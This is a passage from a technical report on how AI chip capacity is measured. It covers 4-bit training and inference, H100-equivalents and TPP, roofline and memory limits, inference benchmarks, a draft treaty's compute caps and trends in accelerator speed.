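Here $L$ is the loss, $D$ is the number of training tokens, $P$ is the number of bits, and $A$, $B$, $E$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. The factor $f(P)$ is 1 at full precision and falls as $P$ decreases. The experiments covered 3 to 12 bits, mostly in integer formats.

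Because the number of training operations grows in proportion to $N$, we can read $f(P)$ as the worth of an operation relative to a full-precision one. TPP assumes that worth is proportional to bits, which would make $f$ a straight line. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) instead uses a curve that rises steeply at first and then flattens, so each extra bit adds less than the one before. The experiments in *QuEST* (2025) also count against a straight line. When they traded precision against model size, 4 bits did slightly better than 3 and consistently better than any higher number.

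Floating-point formats may behave differently from integers. In a theoretical analysis of a simple model, *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) finds that integer rounding reduces both the effective model size and the effective amount of data, while floating-point rounding reduces only the effective amount of data. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) predicts that beyond some point, more data makes a low-precision model worse, and that this point comes later with a larger model or smaller blocks. Nvidia's 550-billion-parameter model was large and used small blocks, and the gap averaged 0.27%, 0.28% and 0.25% at the start of the comparisons after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens. If more data does eventually harm a low-precision model of that size, the effect had not appeared by then.

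### Inference

Inference is easier to do in low precision than training is, because it needs no gradients, which were the most delicate part of 4-bit training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that uses MXFP4 for the weights of its "experts", the sub-networks that take up much of its memory. In the last stage of training, DeepSeek repeatedly rounded those weights to 4 bits so that the rest of the model could adapt to the errors, but still did the multiplications in 8 bits.

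A model with 4-bit weights doesn't necessarily do 4-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Super* measured the speed of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations (the intermediate results that the weights multiply). Under the TPP rules, the longer input determines the format, so these count as 8-bit operations. The 4-bit weights save memory and bandwidth, but the chip doesn't run at its 4-bit arithmetic rate. DeepSeek-V4 does multiply pairs of 4-bit numbers in one component, which selects the parts of a long text the model should attend to.

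OpenAI and DeepSeek release models in this form, which suggests that they find the loss of quality acceptable but doesn't show how large it is. The benchmark scores of Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter model don't show this either, because the researchers ran those tests in 16 bits.

### Weighting by bits, or counting every operation the same

The alternative to TPP's weighting is to ignore the format. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of AI models, counts every operation in a training run as one, whether it is 4-bit, 16-bit or 32-bit. But if a developer publishes only the chips and the training time, Epoch AI still needs the format to look up the right peak rate. For MedBERT, an older medical model, the unknown format could change the estimate by a factor of four.

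For a finished training run, counting every operation equally fits the evidence better than weighting operations by bits. The formula above suggests that, to produce an equally good model, a mostly 4-bit run needs about 1.1 times as many operations as a 16-bit run if the gap is 0.4%, and about 1.6 times as many if it is 1.5%. Weighting by bits implies four times as many, so it would make the 4-bit run look much smaller than the equivalent 16-bit run. However, no fixed ratio applies to a whole model, because a run entirely in 4 bits may diverge however long it continues.

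Counting every operation the same gives a chip far too much credit for low precision. It would make a GB200 four times as valuable at 4 bits as at 16, and a GB300 six times, while Hu measured a training speed-up of 1.5 to 2 times before any allowance for the higher loss. TPP rates the GB200 the same at 4 bits as at 16, and the GB300 1.5 times as high. It undervalues each 4-bit operation but multiplies by a peak rate that training doesn't reach, and the two errors largely cancel.

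TPP can overstate or understate a chip's value, depending on how the chip is used. For an owner who trains in 8 bits, a GB300 is no faster at arithmetic than a GB200, so TPP overstates its value relative to the GB200 by half. In inference, TPP can understate the GB300's value relative to the H100, which has no 4-bit mode and has to do 4-bit work at its 8-bit rate of 1,979 TFLOP/s. On a job that is limited by arithmetic and works well in 4 bits, the GB300's 15,000 TFLOP/s could make it worth up to 7.6 H100s, twice its TPP value. TPP also counts a 32-bit operation as two 16-bit ones, although the extra bits add little for most AI work.

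### How design choices move the score

A designer can change a chip's H100e value by deciding which format to speed up. OpenAI's first chip, an inference accelerator called Jalapeño, is a clear example. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), it does up to 3.4 PFLOP/s (3,400 TFLOP/s) at 8 bits and 13.4 at 4 bits. The 4-bit rate is almost four times the 8-bit rate, where the usual ratio is two. The 8-bit rule and TPP give:

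$$\frac{3{,}400}{1{,}979} \approx 1.7 \qquad\qquad \frac{13{,}400 \times 4}{15{,}824} \approx 3.4$$

A full system of 2,048 Jalapeños is thus either 3,500 or 6,900 H100e. Under a cap of 16 H100e, an owner could have nine of the chips by the 8-bit rule and four by TPP. (The draft treaty's separate limit on memory would allow five.)

OpenAI's tests suggest that the chip's practical value lies between the two results. OpenAI reports that Jalapeño delivers 1.5 to 1.9 times the peak inference throughput per watt of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300. Dividing each chip's H100e by its power rating gives Jalapeño an advantage of 1.2 to 1.4 times by the 8-bit rule and 1.8 to 2.3 times by TPP. But inference also depends on memory, and Jalapeño has high memory bandwidth for its power, so arithmetic alone may not explain the measured advantage.

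Using sparse rates can inflate a chip's score without any change to the chip. Tom's Hardware compares Jalapeño with Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, the generation of the B300 and GB300, and lists Blackwell Ultra at 10 PFLOP/s at 8 bits. The GB300's dense rate is about 5 PFLOP/s, so the 10 is presumably sparse. By that comparison, Jalapeño seems to have a third of the Nvidia chip's 8-bit speed, but if OpenAI's figure for Jalapeño is a dense rate, it has two-thirds. Dividing the sparse 10 by the H100's dense rate would also give the GB300 about 5 H100e instead of 2.5.

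Using sparse rates for every chip wouldn't solve the problem, because the speedup from sparsity varies by format. On Blackwell Ultra, sparsity doubles the rate at 8 bits but raises it by only a third at 4 bits, from 15 to 20 PFLOP/s. Also, few real workloads can run at a sparse rate.

### Counting a training run across formats

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues limits training runs as well as clusters. It bans runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires monitoring above 10^22. A run's count is the higher of its 16-bit equivalent and its total number of operations, so a developer can't get under the limit by switching to a shorter format. The draft doesn't specify how to calculate the equivalent, but the obvious way is to weight operations by bits. A run of 2 × 10^24 4-bit operations would then have an equivalent of only 0.5 × 10^24, but it would still be banned because its total is above the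 limit. For formats longer than 16 bits, the equivalent is higher than the total, so a run of 0.8 × 10^24 32-bit operations would count as 1.6 × 10^24.

In effect, the draft counts all operations of up to 16 bits equally and weights longer formats by their number of bits. Given the evidence from 4-bit training, 4-bit runs need somewhat more operations for the same result. The rule is therefore slightly strict on them, which is better for a safety limit than being too lenient.

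The cap on clusters doesn't fit this rule well. The cap is measured by TPP, which counts a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one, while the training limit counts a 4-bit operation in full. The cap is supposed to make an illegally large run on unmonitored chips too slow to be practical. At their peak rates, 16 H100s would need two years to do 10^24 operations in 16 bits and one year in 8 bits. Four GB300s, which also fit under the cap by TPP, would need a little over six months in 4 bits. Real runs take longer because chips don't reach their peak rates, and Hu's measurements suggest that the shortfall is especially large in 4 bits.

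### Measuring information instead of operations

Some researchers would rather measure how much information a chip processes than decide how much each type of operation is worth. They borrow the idea from communications engineering, where the capacity of a line is given in bits per second whatever the message. An operation would count for as much as it reduces uncertainty about its result:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

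$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about the result $Y$ before the operation, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the inputs $X$ are known, which is zero for an exact digital operation. An analogue chip with noisy circuits leaves some uncertainty, so it would get a lower score. Multiplying by a known zero would score zero because the answer is certain in advance, so sparse rates would no longer get a bonus. A 64-bit multiplier that receives only 4-bit numbers would get no credit for the bits it doesn't use.

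The main difficulty is that the score depends on the data. The same chip would score differently on each job, and an inspector would have to see the data or trust the operator. One could instead rate the chip by the most information it could process with ideal inputs. But a 16-bit result can carry at most 16 bits of information and a 4-bit result at most 4, so this rating is again roughly proportional to the number of bits, as in TPP.

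The amount of information in an operation also doesn't measure how useful it is. Multiplying random numbers would score high on information but wouldn't help train a model. In training, a 4-bit operation can contribute most of what a 16-bit operation does, even though its inputs carry at most a quarter as many bits.

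## Why do fleets with equal H100-equivalents do unequal work?

H100-equivalents measure only how fast a chip can do arithmetic, but software, memory and the links between chips often determine how much work the chip does. For example, an H20 counts as 0.15 H100-equivalents, yet it can generate text slightly faster than an H100.

### The roofline model

The roofline model estimates how fast a chip can do a job from its peak arithmetic rate $R$ and its memory bandwidth $W$. What matters about the job is its intensity $I$, the number of operations the chip does for each byte it reads from memory:

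$$\text{speed} = \min(R,\; W \times I)$$

On a graph, speed rises in a straight line as $I$ increases, then goes flat at $R$. The line bends at $I = R/W$. Memory bandwidth limits speed below the bend, and arithmetic limits it above. An H100 does 989 trillion 16-bit operations and reads 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so its bend is at about 295 operations per byte. An H20 does about 148 trillion operations and reads 4 trillion bytes per second, so its bend is at about 37.

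A model with 30 billion parameters stored in 16 bits takes up 60 gigabytes. To generate one token for one user, the chip reads every weight and does one multiplication and one addition with it. That is two operations for two bytes, an intensity of 1, so memory bandwidth limits the speed on both the H100 and the H20. The H100 takes 18 milliseconds to read the weights and generates 56 tokens per second, using about 0.3% of its arithmetic capacity. The H20 takes 15 milliseconds and generates 67 tokens per second.

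Reading the user's prompt is different because the chip can process all the prompt's tokens together. It uses each weight thousands of times after loading it from memory once. At their peak rates, the H100 takes about 0.6 seconds to process a 10,000-token prompt and the H20 takes about 4. A hardware guide from Baseten, which sells inference services, therefore recommends choosing chips by FLOP/s for prompt processing and for generating images and video.

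Operators raise the intensity of text generation by batching, which means serving many requests at once. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Glossary* compares this to putting several passengers on one bus. With 16-bit weights the intensity is about equal to the number of requests, which gives these speeds for the same model:

| Requests at once | H100, tokens per second | H20, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
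| 1 | 56 | 67 |
| 32 | 1,790 | 2,130 |
| 64 | 3,570 | 2,470 |
| 300 | 16,500 | 2,470 |

The H20 does more work than the H100 up to about 44 requests. At 300 requests, arithmetic speed limits both chips, and the H20 does 0.15 times as much work as the H100, which matches its H100e value.

### Memory capacity

The table leaves out the separate memory that each request needs. A model stores intermediate results for every token it has processed in a key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for each new token. Requests in a batch share the weights, but each has its own cache, so batching doesn't reduce the amount of cache data read per request.

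After loading a 60-gigabyte model, an H100 has 20 of its 80 gigabytes of memory left, and an H20 has 36 of its 96. If each request needs a 1-gigabyte cache (a few thousand tokens in a typical model of this size), the H100 can serve 20 requests at once and the H20 can serve 36. The H100's 20 requests are far fewer than the 295 it would need to use its arithmetic fully. Both chips take about 24 milliseconds to read the weights and all the caches, so the H100 generates about 840 tokens per second and the H20 about 1,500.

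*Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues that the roofline model leaves out memory capacity, and that this is an extremely important limit for AI agents. A system can use little of both its arithmetic throughput and its memory bandwidth, for instance because its caches don't fit in memory and it has to fetch them from somewhere slower.

Memory capacity can also determine whether a server can run a model at all. DeepSeek R1 has about 670 billion parameters, which take up about 670 gigabytes at 8 bits each. Eight H100s have too little memory for that, at 640 gigabytes in total, while eight H20s have enough, at 768. The H20 server can therefore hold the model even though it counts as only 1.2 H100e, while the H100 server, at 8 H100e, can't.

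Memory bandwidth per H100e varies a lot between chips. The table uses the 8-bit rule, and Rubin's figures are provisional.

| Chip | H100e | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | TB/s per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 0.15 | 4.0 | 27 |
| Jalapeño | 1.7 | 15.4 | 9.0 |
| H200 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Ascend 910C | 0.77 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| MI300X | 1.32 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| B200 | 2.3 | 8.0 | 3.5 |
| H100 | 1.0 | 3.35 | 3.35 |
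| GB300 | 2.5 | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Rubin | 9 | 22 | 2.5 |

These ratios complicate a common argument about Chinese computing power. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* imagines two countries with the equivalent of 2 million H100s each. Nvidiana has about 1.55 million chips, including 300,000 of the newest. Huaweiopolis has about 7 million, mostly H20s and other weak or old chips. ChinaTalk concludes that only Nvidiana can train and serve the next generation of models, because Huaweiopolis's chips lack low-precision modes, memory bandwidth and network bandwidth.

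ChinaTalk's argument about memory bandwidth compares single chips, even though the countries have equal H100e. A million H100e of H20s would be nearly 7 million chips, with about eight times the total memory bandwidth of a million H100s. Even the Ascend 910C has slightly more bandwidth per H100e than the B200. Huaweiopolis could therefore do well at serving models that fit on a few chips each. ChinaTalk's arguments about precision and networks are stronger, because the weaker chips have no 4-bit mode and reaching the same H100e would require connecting several times as many of them.

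Counting memory bandwidth alongside arithmetic would capture some of these differences. Epoch AI does this for the world's chips by multiplying shipments of each chip by its bandwidth. The main difficulty is that Nvidia reports H100 and H200 sales together. The two chips count the same in H100e, but their bandwidths differ by 43%, so Epoch AI has to model the shift in sales from the H100 to the H200 using six public data points.

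Epoch AI's count covers only high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the separate memory stacks that most accelerators use. Groq and Cerebras build memory directly into the processor instead. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that Groq's chip has no HBM bandwidth but can move data at 150 terabytes per second, many times faster than a B200.

### Links and software

When a model is spread over several chips, the chips have to exchange results for every token. Eight B200s can together read 64 terabytes per second from their own memory, according to ChinaTalk, but the links between them carry only 14.4 terabytes per second. Links to chips outside the group are even slower.

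The number of chips linked together can matter more than the type of chip. Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026), an analysis by a venture capital firm, cites SemiAnalysis measurements of B200s running DeepSeek R1. Each chip generated 941 tokens per second in an ordinary eight-chip server and 4,130 in a 72-chip rack. Under the 8-bit rule, the rack version of the chip counts as only about 11% more H100e.

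DeepSeek R1 benefits from a large group of chips because it has many experts and each token uses only a few of them. In a 72-chip rack, each chip can hold a small share of the experts and apply them to tokens from all the requests in the rack. Each chip then reads fewer weights per token and has more memory left for caches. Without fast links, the time spent sending tokens between chips would cancel much of this gain.

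Software can change a chip's output even more. Wing reports that AMD's MI355X ran the model Qwen3.5 at 192 tokens per second in February 2026 and 3,660 in May. The hardware was the same, and the nineteenfold gain came from three changes to an open-source inference program. That program presumably supported the chip and the model poorly in February. A fleet of MI355Xs running it then could have been large in H100e but done very little work.

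A model can also suit one type of chip better than others. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* warns that a model designed for Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, may not make full use of AMD's chips or even of Nvidia's next generation.

### Utilisation in training

Training processes large batches of tokens at once, so its intensity is high and arithmetic matters more than it does in text generation. A chip still doesn't reach its peak rate, because it also has to exchange gradients with other chips, move data and do steps other than large multiplications. Utilisation is the share of the peak rate that the model's own arithmetic achieves:

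$$\text{utilisation} \approx \frac{6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens per second}}{\text{number of chips} \times \text{peak rate}}$$

The 6 is a rule of thumb. For each token, training does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four to work out the gradients.

One developer could get two or more times as much training done as another with the same H100e, because well-tuned workloads typically reach 35% to 50% of a chip's peak speed and poorly tuned ones can fall to between 10% and 20%. Hu (2026) measured an 8-billion-parameter model training in 16 bits at 18,800 tokens per second per chip, which needs about 900 TFLOP/s. That is 36% to 40% of the 16-bit peak if the chips were of the B200's generation. Hu's fastest 4-bit program reached about 1,800 TFLOP/s, which is 12% to 20% of the 4-bit peak, depending on the exact chip.

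Utilisation also differs between makes of chip. AMD's MI300X counts as 1.32 H100e, and in 2024 many analysts expected it to beat the H100. Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024), in *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1*, spent five months testing this for SemiAnalysis. They timed multiplications of grids with the sizes that Meta had used to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Format | Chip | Peak (TFLOP/s) | Measured (TFLOP/s) | Share of peak |
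|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | H100 and H200 | 989 | 720 | 73% |
| 16-bit | MI300X | 1,307 | 620 | 47% |
| 8-bit | H100 and H200 | 1,979 | 1,280 | 65% |
| 8-bit | MI300X | 2,615 | 990 | 38% |

On this test, the MI300X was worth 0.86 of an H100 at 16 bits and 0.77 at 8 bits. It achieved this with software that one of AMD's principal engineers had put together by hand, and it was slower with the public version. The MI300X fell further behind when many chips worked together, which Patel and colleagues attribute to AMD's weaker communication software and its looser integration with networking hardware.

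AMD's position has improved since then, at least in inference. In the spring 2026 round of MLPerf, an industry benchmark, nine partner companies submitted results on AMD hardware, and The Decoder reports that their scores were within 4% of AMD's own. This suggests that customers no longer need an AMD engineer to get the advertised performance. The results don't show how the newer chips compare with Nvidia's in training.

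### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

In November 2026 Epoch AI published an alternative to H100e for inference, the Inference Performance Index (IPI), which estimates how many requests from AI agents a chip could serve at once (Li, 2026). The index compares chips by memory and chip-to-chip communication as well as by FLOP/s.

The Russian technology site iXBT describes the method in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*. The modelled agent has a context of 262,000 tokens already stored in its cache, and each request adds about 1,000 new ones. This resembles a coding agent that has read a large body of code and takes one small step after another. The result depends on five properties of the hardware:

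- the arithmetic rate
- the amount of memory
- memory bandwidth
- the speed of the links between chips
- support for low-precision formats

In the 30-billion-parameter example above, where 1 gigabyte of cache held about 4,000 tokens, a single request with such a long context would need about 65 gigabytes. Newer models compress their caches, but memory still limits how many agents a chip can serve.

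By the index, one GB300 can serve 8 times as many requests as an H200, though it counts for only 2.5 times as many H100e by the 8-bit rule. The GB300 has about twice the memory and 1.7 times the bandwidth, so neither difference explains the gap alone, but the advantages can multiply. Suppose a model's trillion parameters take up 1,000 gigabytes in 8 bits. Eight H200s have 1,128 gigabytes, which leaves 16 gigabytes per chip for caches. A rack of 72 GB300s has about 20,000 gigabytes and needs only one copy of the weights, which leaves about 264 gigabytes per chip, or 16 times as much. If both systems store the weights in 4 bits, the ratio of cache space per chip drops to about 3.5. This is an illustration, not Epoch AI's calculation, but it shows how strongly the result can depend on the size of the model and the size of the group of chips.

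Epoch AI also applied the index to all the chips sold so far. *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (Li, 2026) compares that growth with 2.6× growth in 8-bit computing capacity. According to iXBT's report, the year runs from Q2 2025 to Q2 2026, and the 90% interval for inference growth is 4.2× to 5.1×.

Most of the gap comes from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, B300, GB200 and GB300. By mid-2026 it made up 50% of the world's 8-bit capacity but about 73% of the inference capacity. One H100e of Blackwell chips therefore provided about 2.7 times as much agentic inference as one H100e of other chips.

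H100e won't necessarily understate every new generation of chips. In Epoch AI's model, a Rubin chip does 2.2 times as much work as a GB300, but its provisional 8-bit rate is about 3.5 times as high. For this workload, a fleet of Rubins would therefore do less per H100e than a fleet of GB300s. Epoch AI also expects growth in total inference capacity to slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, and if sales keep growing at that rate, the total's annual growth will gradually fall towards 3.3 times.

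The index estimates what the hardware could do, so it doesn't account for the quality of the software or the quirks of particular models. When Epoch AI compared its estimate for the GB300 with measurements on Kimi K3, a large open model, real throughput was about half the estimate. The GB300's eightfold advantage over the H200 still holds if H200s fall short by the same proportion, but it could be as low as fourfold if they come closer to their estimate. The growth figure also depends on the index being about equally accurate for old and new chips.

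### Measured benchmarks

Running real models on the chips avoids the need for a theoretical estimate. MLPerf specifies a model, a data set and a minimum accuracy, usually 99% of the model's accuracy in 16 bits. Companies can submit results in any number format that meets the minimum, so no one has to decide how much a 4-bit operation is worth.

Nvidia lists its own and its partners' results on a Chinese-language page, *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*. Dividing by the number of chips gives a direct comparison of the GB200 and the GB300, which count the same by the 8-bit rule but differ by half by TPP:

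| Model | GB200, tokens per second per chip | GB300, tokens per second per chip | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 6,750 | 8,660 | 1.28 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12,220 | 14,530 | 1.19 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 215 | 271 | 1.26 |

The measured advantage is between 1.2 and 1.3, roughly midway between the two rules. Some of it could come from the GB300's larger memory, and the submitters and system sizes sometimes differed. For instance, the DeepSeek result used 288 chips for the GB300 and 72 for the GB200.

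SemiAnalysis runs its InferenceX benchmark continuously on more than 1,000 chips because software changes so quickly, whereas MLPerf results appear in rounds. Until 2026, InferenceX used single requests of fixed length, such as 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. In August, SemiAnalysis added AgentX, which replays recorded coding-agent sessions. *About InferenceX* describes these as long, with pauses between turns, several agents working in parallel and repeated use of the same cache.

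The results of such tests depend heavily on the speed required per user. A chip can serve many people slowly or a few people quickly, and chips differ in how much total output they lose as the required speed rises. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* compares costs for DeepSeek V4 Pro at 200 tokens per second per user. In its July 2026 cost model, a million tokens cost $1.41 on a B300, about $2.10 on a GB300 and $5.92 on a GB200. The MI355X couldn't reach that speed. The GB200 was 2.75 times as expensive as an ordinary B200 at that speed, although the 72-chip rack had been far ahead in the DeepSeek R1 test. In the AgentX version of the test, none of the listed chips with results reached 200 tokens per second.

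OpenAI's InferenceX results for its Jalapeño chip vary even more widely. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s 700W Jalapeño ASIC outpaces 1,400W Nvidia flagship GPU*, OpenAI claims that the chip's lead over Nvidia's GB300 in throughput per watt was less than 2 times at peak, but 8.6 to 104.3 times at the fastest speeds per user that the GB300 had previously reached. OpenAI's main comparisons left out multi-token prediction, a technique Nvidia's customers commonly use to produce several tokens per step. When the GB300 used it, Jalapeño's lead in peak throughput per watt fell to about 1.5 times.

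Companies that sell chips often help develop the benchmarks. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, released AA-AgentPerf, which Forkast reports was a collaboration with Nvidia. Its main score, agents per megawatt, is the number of agents a system can serve at once per megawatt of measured power while meeting targets for speed and response time. Nvidia claims that the GB300 supports up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200.

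This is hard to compare with Epoch AI's factor of 8, which is per chip. A GB300 needs somewhat less than twice the power of an H200, so 8 times per chip would be about 4 or 5 times per megawatt. The requests in AA-AgentPerf are also much shorter, averaging about 27,000 tokens. The strict speed targets probably account for much of the difference, because a system that barely meets them can serve very few agents. Nvidia also describes the gain as "up to" 20, so 20 is the best case.

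In November 2026, the MLPerf series gained a benchmark for agents, MLPerf Endpoints. NVIDIA (2026) says its Rubin racks lead the first round.

### Why analysts still count arithmetic

A plain arithmetic count has practical advantages over all these measures. Anyone can look up a chip's peak rate and repeat the calculation, without access to the hardware or knowledge of how the owner uses it. The Inference Performance Index depends on the chosen workload, and a different context length would give different ratios. A benchmark score depends on the chosen model, speed target and software, any of which can change within months. If a law had limited clusters by measured tokens per second, the software update for the MI355X could have put a legal cluster over the limit even if its owner had bought no more chips.

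Another advantage of using the peak rate to limit training is that a cluster can't exceed it, provided the count uses the right number format. Poor software, slow links or too little memory can only slow the cluster down. For example, 16 H100s would need two years at their peak rate to complete the largest training run the draft treaty allows, but five years at 40% utilisation. An inspector who knows only the peak rate will therefore overestimate what the cluster can do, which is safer than underestimating it. Scher and colleagues argue in their draft treaty that operations per second matter most, which is reasonable for a treaty mainly concerned with training.

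The argument is much weaker for inference, because a low arithmetic rate doesn't guarantee a low output. If the only limit were 16 H100e, an owner could have 106 H20s, with nearly eight times the memory bandwidth of 16 H100s. The draft's separate limit on memory would allow only 13 H20s.

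## How fast does accelerator performance grow?

The 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs has doubled about every 17 months since 2007. Epoch AI estimates that speed doubles every 2.3 years across a wider range of AI chips. The estimates differ mainly in how they treat matrix units, the dedicated circuits for multiplying grids of numbers that Nvidia added to its chips in 2017. In both, memory has grown much more slowly than arithmetic speed.

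### The two main estimates

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, collected specifications for 102 data-centre GPUs that Nvidia released between 2007 and 2025. For each property, such as speed or memory size, they fitted an exponential curve $Y = \alpha e^{\beta t}$, where $t$ is the release year. The growth rate and doubling time follow from $\beta$:

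$$\text{annual growth} = e^{\beta} - 1 \qquad\qquad \text{doubling time} = \frac{\ln 2}{\beta}$$

For dense 16-bit speed, $\beta$ is about 0.484, which gives growth of 62.3% a year and a doubling time of 1.43 years. Nvidia's chips had no 16-bit mode before 2016, so the fit uses 32-bit speed for the older ones. Memory size grew by 23.4% a year, doubling every 3.3 years, and memory bandwidth grew by 22.6% a year, doubling every 3.4 years. Release prices rose by 14.8% a year.

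Power rose by only 4.6% a year, partly because a standard expansion card can draw no more than about 300 watts, and 60 of the 102 chips are rated between 200 and 300 watts. The most powerful chips don't come as standard cards. When Del Sozzo and colleagues kept only the best GPU of each year, power grew by 8.6% a year, price by 22.7% and 16-bit speed by 68.7%.

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) covers a more varied set of chips, with 47 accelerators that researchers commonly used for machine learning and 1,948 other GPUs for comparison. It found that 32-bit speed doubled every 2.3 years, and memory size and bandwidth about every four. *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024) updated the analysis with Epoch AI's database of over 170 accelerators and found that 16-bit speed grew 36% a year.

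### Why they differ

The same two chips can give either growth rate. Nvidia's 2007 C870 did 0.35 TFLOP/s. Its 2025 B300 does 2,250 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, which is about 6,400 times as fast, or growth of 63% a year. But the B300 reaches that speed with its matrix units. Its ordinary cores do about 80 TFLOP/s at 32 bits, according to Epoch AI, which is 230 times the C870's speed, or growth of 35% a year. The remaining factor of 28 comes from using matrix units on 16-bit numbers.

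Epoch AI records matrix units as a separate series, so its trend for ordinary 16-bit arithmetic doesn't include the jump. Del Sozzo and colleagues switch to the matrix-unit speed as soon as a chip has one. They argue that the two kinds of circuit compete for space on the chip, so a designer can trade one for the other. Nvidia has similarly given up speed in 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists need but AI developers mostly don't. Its 64-bit speed peaked with the H100, and AMD's MI355X is now 63 times as fast as Nvidia's B300 at 64-bit arithmetic.

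For AI, the combined series better describes what buyers got, since AI models do most of their arithmetic on the matrix units. It is less useful for forecasting, because Nvidia can introduce matrix units only once. The first chip to have them, the V100 of 2017, did 125 TFLOP/s according to *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025), about six times as much as the P100 a year earlier. From the V100 to the B300, 16-bit speed grew by only 43% a year. (Stopping at the B200 in 2024, which has the same 16-bit speed as the B300, gives 51%.)

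The choice between typical and leading chips matters less. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, the best GPUs improved only about six percentage points faster than GPUs overall. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that speed per chip in the world's leading systems grew by 60% a year between 2019 and 2025, against 38% for AI chips in general. It suggests that the gap exists because leading systems use leading chips. That is probably part of the reason, but the 38% comes from Epoch AI's way of counting, so the matrix units may well explain more of the gap.

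Leaving out other makers doesn't seem to explain the higher estimate either. In 2017 Nvidia's best chip was 5.1 times as fast as AMD's at 16 bits, but by 2025 AMD's was 12% faster. So AMD's best chips improved more than Nvidia's over those years, partly because AMD didn't add matrix units until 2020.

A much higher figure comes from "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In 2024 he presented a thousandfold gain in eight years, or 138% a year. He compared the P100's 19 TFLOP/s at 16 bits with the B200's 20,000 TFLOP/s at 4 bits with sparsity. Converting the B200 figure to dense 16-bit arithmetic divides it by eight and lowers the growth rate to about 84% a year. That rate still includes the gain from the introduction of matrix units.

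### Where the growth came from

Since the H100, Nvidia has increased the speed of its chips by putting more silicon in each package, making the silicon faster, and increasing the advantage of 4-bit arithmetic. The H100 has one die (a single piece of silicon), while the B200, B300 and Rubin have two. Nvidia plans Rubin Ultra, with four dies, for 2027. The table splits each step into these three parts, using TPP for the total. Rubin's rates are provisional, and Rubin Ultra's are announced figures.

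| Step | Number of dies | 16-bit speed per die | Extra gain at 4 bits | Total (TPP) | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 to B300 | ×2 | ×1.14 | ×1.5 | ×3.4 | ×1.6 |
| B300 to Rubin | ×1 | ×1.8 | ×2.1 | ×3.7 | ×1.6 |
| Rubin to Rubin Ultra | ×2 | ×1 | ×1 | ×2 | ×2 |

The last row assumes that the 16-bit speed doubles along with the 4-bit speed, which is the one Nvidia has announced.

Better manufacturing and better design both contribute to the speed per die. From the H100 to the B300, each die became only 14% faster at 16 bits, although it used about a fifth less power. Most of the chip's speedup came from adding a second die. Rubin's dies are much faster than the B300's, but they use about 64% more power, so the chip does only slightly more 16-bit work per watt.

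Shorter number formats made a larger difference in earlier generations. Epoch AI compared each chip's speed in different formats with its ordinary 32-bit speed, and found that chips were on average about 8 times faster in 16-bit matrix arithmetic and 13 times faster in 8-bit. The H100 was about 15 and 30 times faster, respectively. These gains reflect both the shorter numbers and the matrix units, which the designers optimised for those formats.

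### What can continue

Lower precision has the least room left for further gains. Formats shorter than 4 bits would have hardly any digits for each number, and Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that the number of bits can keep falling. Designers can still devote more of a chip to 4-bit arithmetic, as Nvidia did with the B300 and Rubin, but that speeds up only work that tolerates 4-bit precision.

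Chipmakers can keep adding silicon to each accelerator for some years. Chip-making equipment limits the size of a single die, and Nvidia's dies are already close to that limit, so Nvidia has to join several together to add more. It plans to stack dies on top of one another in Feynman, the generation scheduled to follow Rubin Ultra in 2028.

Extra dies need extra power, though. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia enterprise GPU and CPU roadmaps* gives 1,800 watts for Rubin and 3,600 for Rubin Ultra, compared with 1,100 for the B300. Power per package would more than triple in two years, after growing by 8.6% a year among Nvidia's best chips. Rubin Ultra doubles both Rubin's 4-bit speed and its power, so 4-bit performance per watt stays the same. Such packages also need more elaborate cooling.

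Multi-die packages also make "performance per chip" ambiguous. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin GPUs in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027*, Nvidia planned to call a Rubin rack NVL144 because it has 144 dies, in 72 packages. Tom's Hardware later reported that in Nvidia's 2026 plans, NVL144 is a rack of 144 Rubin Ultra packages, which would have 576 dies. Del Sozzo and colleagues count a package as one chip. Counting dies instead would halve the B300's 16-bit speed per chip.

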